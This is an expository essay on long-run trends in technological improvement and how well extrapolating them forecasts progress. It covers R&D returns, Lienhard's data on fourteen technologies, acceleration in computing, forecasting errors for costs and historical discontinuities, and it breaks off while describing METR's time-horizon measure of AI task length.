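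More recent work questions whether returns have fallen. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. It finds that a 1% increase in R&D raised a firm's productivity by more than it used to, and that the return on an additional dollar of R&D also rose sharply. The paper attributes the stagnation of productivity in the whole economy to obsolescence. Firms find useful ideas more effectively than before, but so do their rivals, so each firm's innovations lose their value sooner. Another version of the paper adds that this faster obsolescence slows the accumulation of R&D capital, the stock of past research that still benefits a firm.

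Returns for firms can rise even as research productivity in chips falls. A chipmaker with a better processor gains partly by taking customers from its competitors, and that part of its return adds nothing to the industry's progress. Obsolescence can't directly explain the fall in research productivity. A rival's new design may destroy the commercial value of an old one, but engineers still know how to make components as small as before, so the record for density does not fall. Rivalry could still have increased the research effort behind each step by leading several companies to pay for the same advance. This duplication would appear as a low λ in the research-effort equation, and less of the rise in effort would then reflect harder problems.

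Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, examine the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth. They find that the average number of patents per unit of R&D input has risen, and that firms that increase their R&D get at least as large a percentage increase in patents as before. Firms whose patenting grows faster also have faster growth in labour productivity, and this relationship has been fairly steady. However, the average growth of firms after allowing for patents has declined. Fort and colleagues conclude that firms' innovative efforts have contributed as much to growth over the last four decades as they used to, so the slowdown must come from something else. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

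Patents are an uncertain measure of ideas. Companies can file more of them for the same amount of invention, for instance to protect themselves against lawsuits. The percentage improvement each patent represents can also change from decade to decade. If chip engineers produced more patents per researcher in 2014 than in 1971, but each patent raised density by a much smaller percentage, ideas would have become easier to find while faster chips became more expensive to develop.

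The cause of the falling returns affects what would happen if research effort stopped growing. If the easy improvements have run out, β is high and progress in density would slow in much the same way as in the constant-effort example. If much of the added effort went into duplicated work, companies could slow their hiring and lose less progress, especially if they shared more of their results.

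## Whether the rate of improvement stays constant

With research effort fixed at its 1971 level, chip density would have grown by a smaller percentage each year. If better chips had paid for more research faster than the problems became harder, the percentage would have risen. Both cases follow from a more general version of the reinvestment model:

dQ/dt = iQ^p.

The percentage growth rate is then i · Q^(p − 1). It is constant when p is 1, falls as performance improves when p is below 1, and rises when p is above 1. In terms of the research-effort equation, p is 1 + φλ − β. For chips with constant effort and a β of 0.19, p is about 0.81.

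### Why short records are not enough

Suppose that Q starts at 1 and at first grows by 5% a year. For any p other than 1, the solution is

Q(t) = [1 + (1 − p) · i · t]^(1/(1 − p)).

| Year | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 7.6 | 12.2 | 32 |
| 90 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 100 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

When p is above 1, the curve reaches infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. No real machine can follow such a curve to the end, so this growth must eventually break down.

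An engineer with 20 years of data would have trouble telling which curve the technology was following. On a logarithmic plot, each curve stays within about 3% of a straight line between its endpoints, which is less than the scatter in most real data. She would fit an exponential in every case and estimate an interest rate of 4.6%, 5.0% or 5.6%, depending on the curve.

Nothing in the arguments for reinvestment implies that p should be exactly 1. Raising the metric to a higher power brings p closer to 1 but never makes it equal to 1. Squaring the metric, for example, halves the distance between p and 1, so if p is 1.2 for components per unit of length, it is 1.1 for components per unit of area.

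### Lienhard's fourteen technologies

Telling the curves apart usually takes a century or more of data. Lienhard (1979), in *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s*, collected records for fourteen technologies, including one record that covers five centuries.

Lienhard, a professor of mechanical engineering, included a technology only if it was too complex for a few inventions to complete. Its improvement had to be measurable and limited only by human ingenuity and the state of supporting technologies. Engineers also had to have a clear motive for raising the metric, so he left out the height of buildings, the span of bridges and the size of ships, but kept the depth of wells because drillers wanted oil. He left out divers who used only breathing gear because the human body limits how deep they can go.

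Lienhard used two more rules to decide where a series ended. He considered a technology replaced when a new development changed the character of the device, as electrical timekeeping did with the mechanical clock, and complete when further inventions could not keep improving it.

He assumed that an engineer's productive career lasts about 30 years and wrote performance as

Q = Q₀ · n^((t − t₀)/30),

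where n is the factor by which a technology improves in one such generation. The doubling times in the table follow from his values of n.

| Technology | Metric | Period | n | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clocks | Accuracy | 1400–1920 | 1.95 | 31 |
| Steam power | Thermal efficiency | 1742–1850 | 2.5 | 23 |
| Flight | Maximum height | 1792–1961 | 2.64 | 21 |
| Land transport | Speed | 1803–1965 | 1.86 | 34 |
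| Well drilling | Depth | 1841–1962 | 2.52 | 22 |
| Refrigeration | Inverse temperature | 1860–1936 | 21.5 | 7 |
| Diving vehicles | Depth | 1865–1960 | 3.46 | 17 |
| Incandescent light | Lumens per watt | 1880–1960 | 6.4 | 11 |
| Air transport | Speed | 1884–1967 | 10.1 | 9 |
| Radio | Broadcast frequency | 1896–1960 | 18,500 | 2.1 |
| Liquid-fuelled rockets | Maximum height | 1926–1957 | 807 | 3.1 |
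| Particle accelerators | Particle energy | 1930–1960 | 100,000 | 1.8 |
| Computers | Bits per addition time | 1945–1970 | 1 trillion | 0.8 |
| Integrated circuits | Components per circuit | 1959–1976 | 2 billion | 1.0 |

Lienhard concluded that a technology keeps improving at the rate it starts with until it is replaced or complete. His most impressive example is land transport, whose top speed rose from 17 miles per hour for a steam car in 1803 to 614 for a record-breaking car in 1965. The rate of improvement stayed about the same after companies set up research laboratories and even after aeroplanes had become much faster than anything on the ground.

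Clocks did not improve at a steady rate. According to Lienhard's data, the best clocks of about 1580 were wrong by 30 seconds a day, and one clock of 1758 was wrong by only a tenth of a second, so accuracy doubled about every 22 years. Between 1758 and 1904 it doubled only about every 53 years, and the 1850 figure for Greenwich Observatory is slightly worse than the 1758 figure. Lienhard noticed that the eighteenth-century clocks were ahead of the trend line and that later ones fell back to it. The correlation over the whole period is still 0.97, although the rate changed by a factor of more than two. The medieval figures, which fix one end of the line, are historians' guesses.

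His rules also make his conclusion hard to disprove. He can call a technology complete if it slows, or say that something new has replaced it if it speeds up. He treats the change from steam cars to railways and petrol cars as improvement within land transport, but treats flight as a replacement. This division is sensible, but a different one would produce different rates.

### The role of expectations

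Lienhard attributes constant rates of improvement to people's expectations. Engineers and the public get used to a certain percentage improvement in a device, and within one generation they neither demand nor accept more. The next generation learns its expectations from the last. Cars and trains did not improve faster once research laboratories existed. That is hard to explain if the rate depends mainly on research effort, but Lienhard's account would explain it.

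The explanation has two weaknesses. Lienhard first thought a doubling per generation was a natural guess, but his values of n range from less than 2 to a trillion. Expectations alone don't explain why people got used to such different rates. The data for computers also cover only 25 years, less than one career, so no generation could have inherited that rate from an earlier one.

Koh and Magee reject a related explanation, the self-fulfilling prophecy, because so many trends began before anyone had forecast them. (The trend in data storage, for example, is much older than the name Kryder's Law.) They also consider a weaker version, in which engineers become aware of a rate and work towards it, but dismiss it because it no longer involves a prophecy. That is an objection to the name more than to the idea, and Lienhard's explanation is of this weaker kind. People can have a sense of how much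 better next year's engine ought to be without seeing a graph. To test this, historians would have to find out what engineers expected at the time, and Lienhard suggested studying their letters.

### Faster rates in newer technologies

In Lienhard's table, the technologies that began later generally improved faster. To describe this, he used the time constant T = 30/ln n, the number of years a technology takes to improve by a factor of e, or about 2.72. The four technologies that began before 1832 have values of T between 31 and 49 years. For later ones he fitted the curve

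T = 40 · exp(−(t₀ − 1832)/35.8),

where t₀ is the year in which the technology began. Each technology keeps its own rate, so its p is 1, but one that begins 25 years later improves about twice as fast. Lienhard concluded that technology had begun to "breed more technology", and he connected the change with the rise of industrial research laboratories and professional engineers.

Lienhard also extended the curve to his own day. If the trend continued, a device invented in 1979 would improve by a factor of e every eight months, or about 5-million-fold in a decade. He later told a general audience in the University of Houston's *Double in a Lifetime* that new technologies now double in quality within months.

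The table compares the curve with later measurements of growth rates, from Koh and Magee and from Triulzi and Magee's data. The first year of each series is used as the year the technology began.

| Technology | First year of data | Lienhard's curve | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication bandwidth | 1850 | 4% | 19% |
| Electric motors, power per kilogram | 1881 | 10% | 3% |
| Batteries, energy per kilogram | 1884 | 11% | 3% |
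| Electric power transmission | 1889 | 12% | 13% |
| Calculations per second | 1890 | 13% | 37% |
| Genome sequencing per dollar | 1970 | 118% | 29% |
| Optical fibre per dollar | 1988 | 195% | 65% |

A technology's data can begin after its invention. Dating batteries from 1859, when the lead-acid battery was invented, lowers the prediction to 5%, which is still too high. For the two most recent technologies, the curve overestimates the rate by a factor of three or four. Optical fibre improved the fastest of the 30 technologies in Triulzi and Magee's data, but less than half as fast as Lienhard expected of devices invented in 1979. Some of the rates that Singh and colleagues predicted from patents are high enough to match Lienhard's expectation, but nobody has confirmed them by measurement.

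The kind of technology seems to matter more than its starting date. In the table, nineteenth-century information technologies improved much faster than Lienhard's curve predicts, and batteries and motors improved more slowly. His early cases are mostly mechanical, while his fastest late ones include radio, computers and integrated circuits. The rise in his rates may therefore come from a change in what people invented, rather than from faster improvement in comparable technologies. Only four of his technologies began before 1832, too few to establish that rates had been constant until then.

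### Acceleration in computing

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, claims that the rate of improvement rises even within a single technology. He plotted the computing speed per $1,000 of 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century, and on a logarithmic scale the points curved upward. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2000. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth because the growth rate also grows exponentially.

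His impression was common at the time. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray wrote in *What Next?* that progress in information technology seemed to be accelerating, though he added that exponential growth can't continue forever.

The economist William Nordhaus instead found, in *The Progress of Computing* (2001), perhaps a tenfold improvement in the century before the Second World War and average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* also finds one major break around the war. Kurzweil's fitted formula gives almost the same average after 1940, about 51% a year, but it also gives a 6,000-fold improvement between 1900 and 1940. Kurzweil and Nordhaus therefore disagree mainly about how much mechanical calculators improved, and much of the case for gradual acceleration depends on those early machines.

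The most careful statistical test is in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, by Béla Nagy and three colleagues. They reanalysed six of Koh and Magee's series: data storage, bandwidth and calculations per second, each with and without an adjustment for cost. Five go back to the nineteenth century. Nagy and his colleagues fitted the curve

y(t) = [1 + λ(α + βt)]^(1/λ),

where λ, α and β are constants unrelated to those in the research-effort equation. This is the solution of dQ/dt = iQ^p, with λ equal to 1 − p. They found that λ was below zero in all six series by a statistically significant amount, which means that p was above 1 and doubling times became shorter.

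Nagy and his colleagues could not determine which kind of acceleration it was. Two exponentials joined at a break fitted five of the six series slightly better than the curve with a singularity, and Kurzweil's double exponential did slightly worse in four, but the differences were too small to matter. The curves nearly coincide over the period the data cover and diverge widely afterwards. The estimated dates of the singularities were too uncertain to be useful. Nagy and his colleagues also warn that fitting past data is a poor test of a forecast, and they quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's remark that one can tell almost any story by choosing where to divide a curve.

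The six series are also not independent tests, because they cover only three functions, and in all three electronic or optical devices replaced older ones during the twentieth century. The statistical model also assumes that departures from the trend fade with time. If technology follows a random walk, as Singh and colleagues believe, a lucky decade raises performance permanently, and a few lucky decades late in the series can look like acceleration. The evidence against a single constant rate is good, but probably weaker than the significance tests imply.

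More recent data do not support continued acceleration. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, accounted for new types of chip and cloud computing, and found that the cost of computation was still falling rapidly but had been falling more slowly since the mid-2010s. Under Kurzweil's formula, speed per dollar would have been more than doubling every year by 2023.

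Battery improvement may have accelerated too. Koh and Magee found that the energy batteries store per kilogram rose 2.8% a year between 1884 and 2005, while Triulzi and Magee's data give 7% a year between 1970 and 2004. If both figures are right, an old technology began improving faster, which Lienhard thought never happened. But Jurvetson's warning applies here, because the faster rate comes from a shorter and more recent period.

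### When computers design computers

Moravec's equations describe one way in which computing could accelerate. If computers do all the research, so that knowledge W and computer speed V follow dW/dt = V = exp(W), the solution is

V = −1/t,

where t is negative and reaches zero at the singularity. Speed is 1 at t = −1, 10 at t = −0.1 and 100 at t = −0.01. Differentiating gives dV/dt = V², so p is 2.

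Moravec thought a mixture more realistic, with people working at a steady pace and computers gradually overtaking them:

dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1).

The growth rate of V is then 1 + V. While V is small, computers contribute almost nothing to research and growth is nearly exponential. Suppose people alone would double computer speed every two years. When computers contribute 1% as much to research as people do, speed grows only 1% faster than without them, and the singularity is about 13 years away. At 10%, it is about 7 years away. When computers and people contribute equally, it is 2 years away. In this model, people could see almost no sign of the coming acceleration in a long and very regular exponential record.

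Moravec found that a singularity still occurs if V grows only as exp(√W), and that growth becomes exponential only when V is proportional to W. He could not solve the cases between V = W and V = W². *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* shows more generally that if computers do all the research and dW/dt = W^a, any a above 1 leads to a singularity. Kurzweil nevertheless prefers the double exponential, which accelerates without ever becoming infinite, because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy.

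Some of Gray's figures suggest that this feedback was not yet strong in the 1990s and that people's own work still set the pace of research. He estimated that the scientific literature in his field grew about 15% a year, doubling every five years, while the technology grew 59% a year, doubling every 18 months. If researchers had gained knowledge in proportion to computing power, what they added each year should also have grown by 59%. The number of papers is a crude measure of knowledge, but the difference between the two rates is large.

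### S-curves and physical limits

Steam power is a well-documented case of slowing improvement. Lienhard's figures for thermal efficiency rise from about 0.6% for Thomas Newcomen's early engines to about 14% in 1843. At that rate, efficiency would have reached 100% around 1911. The best figure he gives for that period is 27%, from 1902, and Koh and Magee put steam turbines at about 40% in 2000. Efficiency grew 3.1% a year before 1850, about 1.1% a year in the second half of the nineteenth century, and 0.4% a year in the twentieth. Lienhard attributes the slowdown to the limits of materials and the second law of thermodynamics.

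A series that covers both periods gives a much slower rate. Grant Walker, a mechanical engineer at the University of Calgary, collected efficiencies for coal-fired engines over almost 300 years. *Exponential Technology Improvements* plots his data and finds a doubling time of about 60 years, compared with 23 in Lienhard's table. Koh and Magee's rate of 1.3% a year, which also covers about three centuries, implies a doubling time of 54 years. All three sources describe the trend as exponential. Walker's data also contain a sudden jump at James Watt's engine, which improved efficiency as much as 60 years of normal progress.

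The simplest equation for an S-curve adds a ceiling, L, to the reinvestment model:

dQ/dt = iQ(1 − Q/L).

If performance Q starts at 1, the improvement rate i is 5% a year and the ceiling L is 100, Q is 2.67 after 20 years, compared with 2.72 for the pure exponential. After 100 years, it is 60 instead of 148. The ceiling can't be determined from early data, as with the S-curve fitted to Moore's first chips, but engineers know the ceiling for thermal efficiency from physics.

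Koh and Magee accept S-curves for the spread of a product, but not for its performance. The share of households that own a telephone, for example, can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to level off. Singh and colleagues add that some reported plateaus in performance did not last. In the business scholar Clayton Christensen's data on components, the plateaus were specific to individual firms. Rebecca Henderson found that the apparent limit of optical lithography, the process for printing circuits on chips, was temporary.

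Kurzweil combines the two patterns. Each method of computing follows an S-curve, but a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit, so overall progress continues. He counts five methods in the twentieth century: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In 2001 he expected Moore's Law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow. The change from piston engines to gas turbines also fits this description.

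A chain of S-curves is exponential only if the successors arrive on a regular schedule. Suppose each new method improves performance 100-fold before it reaches its limit. If a new one arrives every 40 years, the average growth rate is 11.5% a year. If the next takes 60 years, the rate drops to 7.7%, and if none arrives, progress stops. Kurzweil assumes that successors will come at least as quickly as before, but the past supports this only for technologies that found successors. Airliners found none, and Lienhard suggested in 1979 that there was little motive left to make aircraft faster, because starting, stopping and turning already determined how fast a passenger could travel.

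### How close p is to 1

Even Kurzweil's figures imply a p only slightly above 1. He estimates that the doubling time fell from three years to one while speed per dollar rose roughly a trillion-fold. A threefold rise in the growth rate over that range corresponds to a p of about 1.04. This small departure from an exponential is visible because computing has improved so much. A p of 1.1 is unlikely because it would have raised the growth rate about 16-fold over the same range.

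Engine data are much less informative. Koh and Magee's trend implies a 520-fold rise in power per kilogram over 121 years. With a p of 1.1, the growth rate would have nearly doubled in that time, and with a p of 0.9, it would have fallen by almost half. Either would be hard to rule out, because the data are uncertain and combine many kinds of machine. A constant interest rate is a reasonable approximation for engines, but the data don't show that p is exactly 1.

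Thermal efficiency is the clearest exception. Its growth rate fell by seven-eighths while efficiency was still below half of its absolute maximum. Lienhard leaves out the period of slower growth because he considers the technology complete. This is reasonable if the aim is to study how ingenuity improves machines, but a forecaster can't do the same because she doesn't know in advance when a technology will be complete.

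## How well past trends have forecast technology

A forecaster who extends a trend can't know whether progress is about to slow down, but can find out how wrong such forecasts have usually been. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured this for the costs of 53 technologies. They first contrast three sources of electricity. The price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years with no clear trend, nuclear power has become two or three times as expensive since its early days, and the price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013. A sceptic could reasonably ask why any of these patterns should continue. Asking experts is not obviously safer, since for several decades they underestimated American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

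### Costs as a random walk

The usual method is to fit a straight line to the logarithm of cost and extend it. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a shortage pushes the price 20% above the line, the forecast for next year is back on the line. Farmer and Lafond instead use a random walk with drift,

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ,

where y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock. After the same shortage, they would expect the price to fall at its usual rate from the new, higher level.

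The estimated drift is the logarithm of the last price minus the logarithm of the first, divided by the number of years between them, so only those two prices matter. A product that went from $100 to $60 in five years has an estimated drift of −0.102 per year, which gives a forecast of $21.60 for ten years after the last price.

### How the error grows

Let ℰ be the forecast error, measured in logarithms, and K the estimated size of a typical yearly shock. If the forecaster has m yearly changes to work with and looks τ years ahead, the average squared error is

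E[(ℰ/K)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) · (τ + τ²/m).

The first τ comes from future shocks. They are independent, so they partly cancel, and their combined variance grows only in proportion to time. This part of the error would remain even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly.

The term τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift. If a forecaster's estimate is off by 1% a year, her forecast is off by about 10% after ten years and 20% after twenty, so the squared error grows with τ². A longer record improves the estimate. This term becomes the larger of the two terms when she forecasts further ahead than her data reach back. The fraction at the front accounts for her also having to estimate K. It is 2 when m is 5, and only 1.07 when m is 30.

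Suppose K is 0.10, so costs typically end the year about 10% above or below what the drift alone would give. The table shows the typical error as a factor, calculated from the square root of the formula.

| Years ahead | 5 yearly changes | 30 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 1.8 |

With the short record, a product forecast to cost $10 in 20 years could easily cost $2.50 or $40.

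### Testing the formula

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, most of them chemicals, and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and American corn. They tested the other 53 by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done, using six years of data for each forecast and predicting costs up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

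The forecast errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. This is probably because shocks are correlated from one year to the next, so a good year tends to follow another good year. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. With θ at 0.63, the expected errors matched the real ones at nearly every horizon.

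Dividing each error by its expected size puts a one-year forecast for beer and a 20-year forecast for transistors on the same scale. The pooled, scaled errors lay close to a single bell-shaped curve, the Student t distribution, and a statistical test found no significant departure from it. This is striking because the group included both milk, whose cost fell about 2% a year, and DNA sequencing, whose cost more than halved every year.

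The agreement is partly a result of Farmer and Lafond choosing θ = 0.63 to match the errors. When they estimated θ directly from the individual technologies, the average was about 0.25, and the test rejected that value. Still, adjusting one number can't guarantee a match at 20 horizons, so the agreement is substantial evidence.

Longer records also produced better forecasts, by about as much as the formula implies, up to the 16 yearly changes that Farmer and Lafond tested most fully. If improvement rates had been shifting quickly, including older data would have made the forecasts worse. This supports a roughly constant rate over a few decades, but not over centuries. Farmer and Lafond suggest that the exponential may be a good approximation only for about 50 years or less.

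The method would probably perform slightly worse in use than it did in the test, for two reasons. Beyond about 11 years, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast, though there is little evidence at those horizons. Farmer and Lafond also selected technologies using their complete records, which forecasters would not have had. A product that became cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten might never have been included.

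### The forecast for solar modules

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. Farmer and Lafond estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15 from 33 yearly changes. With these values, their method gives a central forecast of about 25 cents for 2025 and 15 cents for 2030, in 2013 dollars. They estimated about a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

These forecasts have wide ranges. For 2025, the formula gives a 95% range of about 5 cents to $1.27. Prices of 10 cents and 60 cents would both be consistent with the forecast, but they would affect the electricity industry very differently. One technology's price in one year is therefore a weak test of the method, and the thousands of forecasts from past dates are much better evidence.

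The method can also compare technologies. Suppose a rival technology cost a third as much as solar in 2013 and does not improve on average. Solar has an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years (ln 3 / 0.10). Random shocks make the crossing date uncertain but don't change this central estimate.

### Accurate forecasts without a known cause

Forecasts based on Wright's law use cumulative production instead of the date, but their errors are usually much the same. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* covers 51 technologies, nearly all from the same collection. Wright's law did slightly better at the longest horizons, but few forecasts reach that far, and it again had the advantage of using actual later production figures.

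The two forecasts agree because cumulative production grows very smoothly. A boom or slump changes one year's output a great deal but hardly affects a total built up over decades. For production that grows at an average rate g, the paper derives an approximate relation:

variance of growth in cumulative production ≈ variance of growth in yearly production × tanh(g/2).

If yearly production grows by 10% on average, give or take 10 percentage points, cumulative production also grows by about 10% on average, but give or take only 2.2 points, so it grows at a nearly constant rate. For solar modules, Wright's law gives a yearly change of −0.1209 in the logarithm of cost, and the time trend gives −0.1213.

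Cumulative production of solar modules had been growing at a continuous rate of about 32% a year. If that rate fell by half, Wright's law would predict that the cost after ten years would be 55% of its starting level, while the time trend would predict 30%. Both had been equally accurate in earlier forecasts, so a forecaster could not use their past accuracy to choose between them.

If the hidden cause is reinvestment or growing research effort, extending the line also works as long as that cause keeps growing as before. A government that wants to know whether subsidies will make solar power cheaper needs more than an accurate trend, because subsidies would change production growth, which is one of the possible causes. Lafond and his co-authors stress that the link between production and cost is well established but causation is not.

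Production is also hard to forecast. Farmer and Lafond calculated that if solar energy kept growing at 42.5% a year, as it had since 1983, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They presented this as a simple extrapolation and warned that production seems more likely than cost to depart systematically from an exponential. The warning is justified, because on the same trends solar would supply more than 100% of the world's energy about five years later.

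### Forecasting when something becomes possible

To predict when a technology will make something possible, and not only how much it will cost, a forecaster needs a threshold as well as a trend. Dividing the forecast's logarithmic error by the annual rate of improvement gives a rough error in years.

Technologies that improve faster cross any given gap sooner, but Farmer and Lafond found that they are also less predictable, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the rate of improvement. At a rate of 10% a year K is about 0.10, and at 50% it is 0.40. With 30 yearly changes of data and a threshold ten years away, the typical error in the forecast date is between three and four years at both rates, or between four and five if shocks carry over. This assumes the forecaster knows exactly where the threshold is.

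In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo used aviation as an analogy for AI. He argued that an observer in the late nineteenth century could have forecast powered flight by asking when engines would match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, and expecting aeroplanes within a few years of that date.

Kokotajlo started writing on a hunch that power-to-weight ratio was what mattered, before he had the data. Halfway through the first draft, he looked up the engine of the Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. During the second draft, he hired a research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, to collect figures for other engines. On the resulting graph, the ratio rises over time, and flight arrives at about the point where engines match birds.

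Kokotajlo acknowledges gaps in the data. Nanjajjar could not find the power or weight of many engines, although Kokotajlo thinks sources would have mentioned any that were far ahead of their time. For many steam engines, they had only the weight of the whole locomotive. Kokotajlo guesses the engine was about half of that weight, which would double the power-to-weight ratio for those points, though the two steam engines with the highest ratios needed no correction. The figure for birds comes from one species.

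Kokotajlo claims that engine power determined the decade in which people first flew, but his threshold, the power-to-weight ratio of the average bird's muscles, is barely precise enough to show that. He says the graph would look basically the same if that ratio were twice or half as large. This is true on a logarithmic plot, but Koh and Magee's data imply that the power-to-weight ratio of engines doubled every 13 to 16 years, so a factor of two would move the date when engines crossed the threshold by more than a decade. The shift would be smaller if the lightest engines improved unusually fast around 1900.

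Hindsight is a further problem. Choosing the variable in advance prevented Kokotajlo from searching through many measures for one that fitted, but he already knew when aeroplanes were invented and that light engines had been important, which an observer in 1890 did not. He also chose flight as the example, and fusion power might have given a less encouraging result. Physicists have long known which temperatures and pressures fusion needs, yet commercial power stations did not follow quickly. Kokotajlo calls the case weak evidence and would like a broader study of machines that have a counterpart in nature.

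It is also unclear why the threshold should be bird muscle. Aeroplanes don't flap their wings, and the power they need depends on their weight, speed and drag, so better wings and propellers let people fly with a worse engine. The Wrights tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel and worked out how to steer and balance an aircraft, which others had not managed. Kokotajlo replies that such work decided who flew first but not in which decade, since a more powerful engine makes the design problem easier and someone else would soon have solved it.

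He is probably right that aeroplanes would have come eventually without the Wrights. But a graph of engines doesn't show how long the Wrights' rivals would have taken to solve control, and a ten-year delay would have made the forecast wrong. He imagined, for example, that with engines 100 times as powerful, people could fly a crude craft with rotors and a low centre of gravity. As he later acknowledged, a low centre of gravity does not stabilise such a craft, so even with abundant power somebody would have had to work out how to control it.

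The history of aviation is good evidence that powered flight could not have come much earlier, because nineteenth-century inventors lacked light enough engines. It is weaker evidence that powered flight had to follow soon after those engines were ready.

### How often trends jump

A trend can also break before it reaches the threshold. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated 2020) examined 38 historical trends for sudden jumps, including ship size, bridge length and the temperature at which materials superconduct. Kokotajlo was one of its main authors.

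The researchers measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reached 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5, a jump of 95 years. They counted jumps of at least 10 years, and judged by eye which were clear breaks and which might be noise in an irregular trend.

| Size of jump | Number of jumps | Trends with at least one (of 38) |
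|---|---|---|
| 10 years or more | 88 | 20 |
| 100 years or more | 39 | 15 |
| 10 years or more, clear break | 20 | 16 |
| 100 years or more, clear break | 14 | 12 |

The 14 largest clear breaks from past trends came from ten events, including the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt.

On average, the trends AI Impacts studied had about a 0.1% chance per year of a clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate, or about 2% over a 20-year forecast. AI Impacts selected trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. But Grace (2020) notes in *Discontinuous progress in history* that most of the jumps happened after 1800, while some of the trends go back thousands of years, so the average could understate the risk for a modern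 trend.

Measuring jumps in years makes slow trends look more erratic than fast ones. Before the pyramids, the tallest structures took about 7,000 years to grow from 5 to 13 metres, so adding 20 centimetres amounted to more than a century of progress. At a growth rate of 36.8% a year, a sudden tenfold improvement in computing would amount to only about seven years of progress. The lack of large jumps in a fast-moving field is therefore weaker evidence of smooth progress than it seems.

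Jumps were most common in desirable features that are not a product's main purpose. The 16 such trends, which include the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Somebody with enough money can push a single feature far beyond what most buyers want. Germany's Paris Gun of the First World War fired shells about 25 miles high, when the previous record was around one mile, but it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city. Unit cost is harder to improve by spending lavishly, which may be one reason Farmer and Lafond's forecasts worked as well as they did.

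Whether something counts as a jump also depends on which curve the forecaster extends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential or a straight line through the sizes of British warships. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of that curve. Ship sizes did not keep following it. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and nobody built a larger ship for about 40 years.

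Some jumps happen when a smooth trend crosses a threshold. Early aeroplanes were about as fast as ocean liners and kept getting faster, but until 1919 none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the Atlantic nonstop. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown first did it, they travelled about four times as fast as the quickest liner. A forecaster could have seen this coming by following the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by following ships alone. Grace makes the same point about intercontinental missiles. An unpowered missile must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first to do it was bound to break the speed record by a wide margin.

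A change in the rate of improvement can matter more than the jump itself. Grace counted relatively sharp changes of rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one of the changes coincided with a jump, although she describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. After a change like this, the old data are a poor guide, so the forecaster has to start collecting data again. In the earlier example with a K of 0.10, having only 5 yearly changes instead of 30 raises the typical error of a 20-year forecast from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of 4.1.

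## What AI trend lines can and cannot forecast

Forecasters of AI progress have only a few years of data, and the rate of improvement seems to have changed partway through. Most rely on two trend lines. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks AI can complete, while the research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score.

### METR's time horizon

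An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures the task's difficulty rather than the AI's working time, which is usually several times shorter than a person's when the AI succeeds.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which can be written as

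P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b).

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and b measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half.

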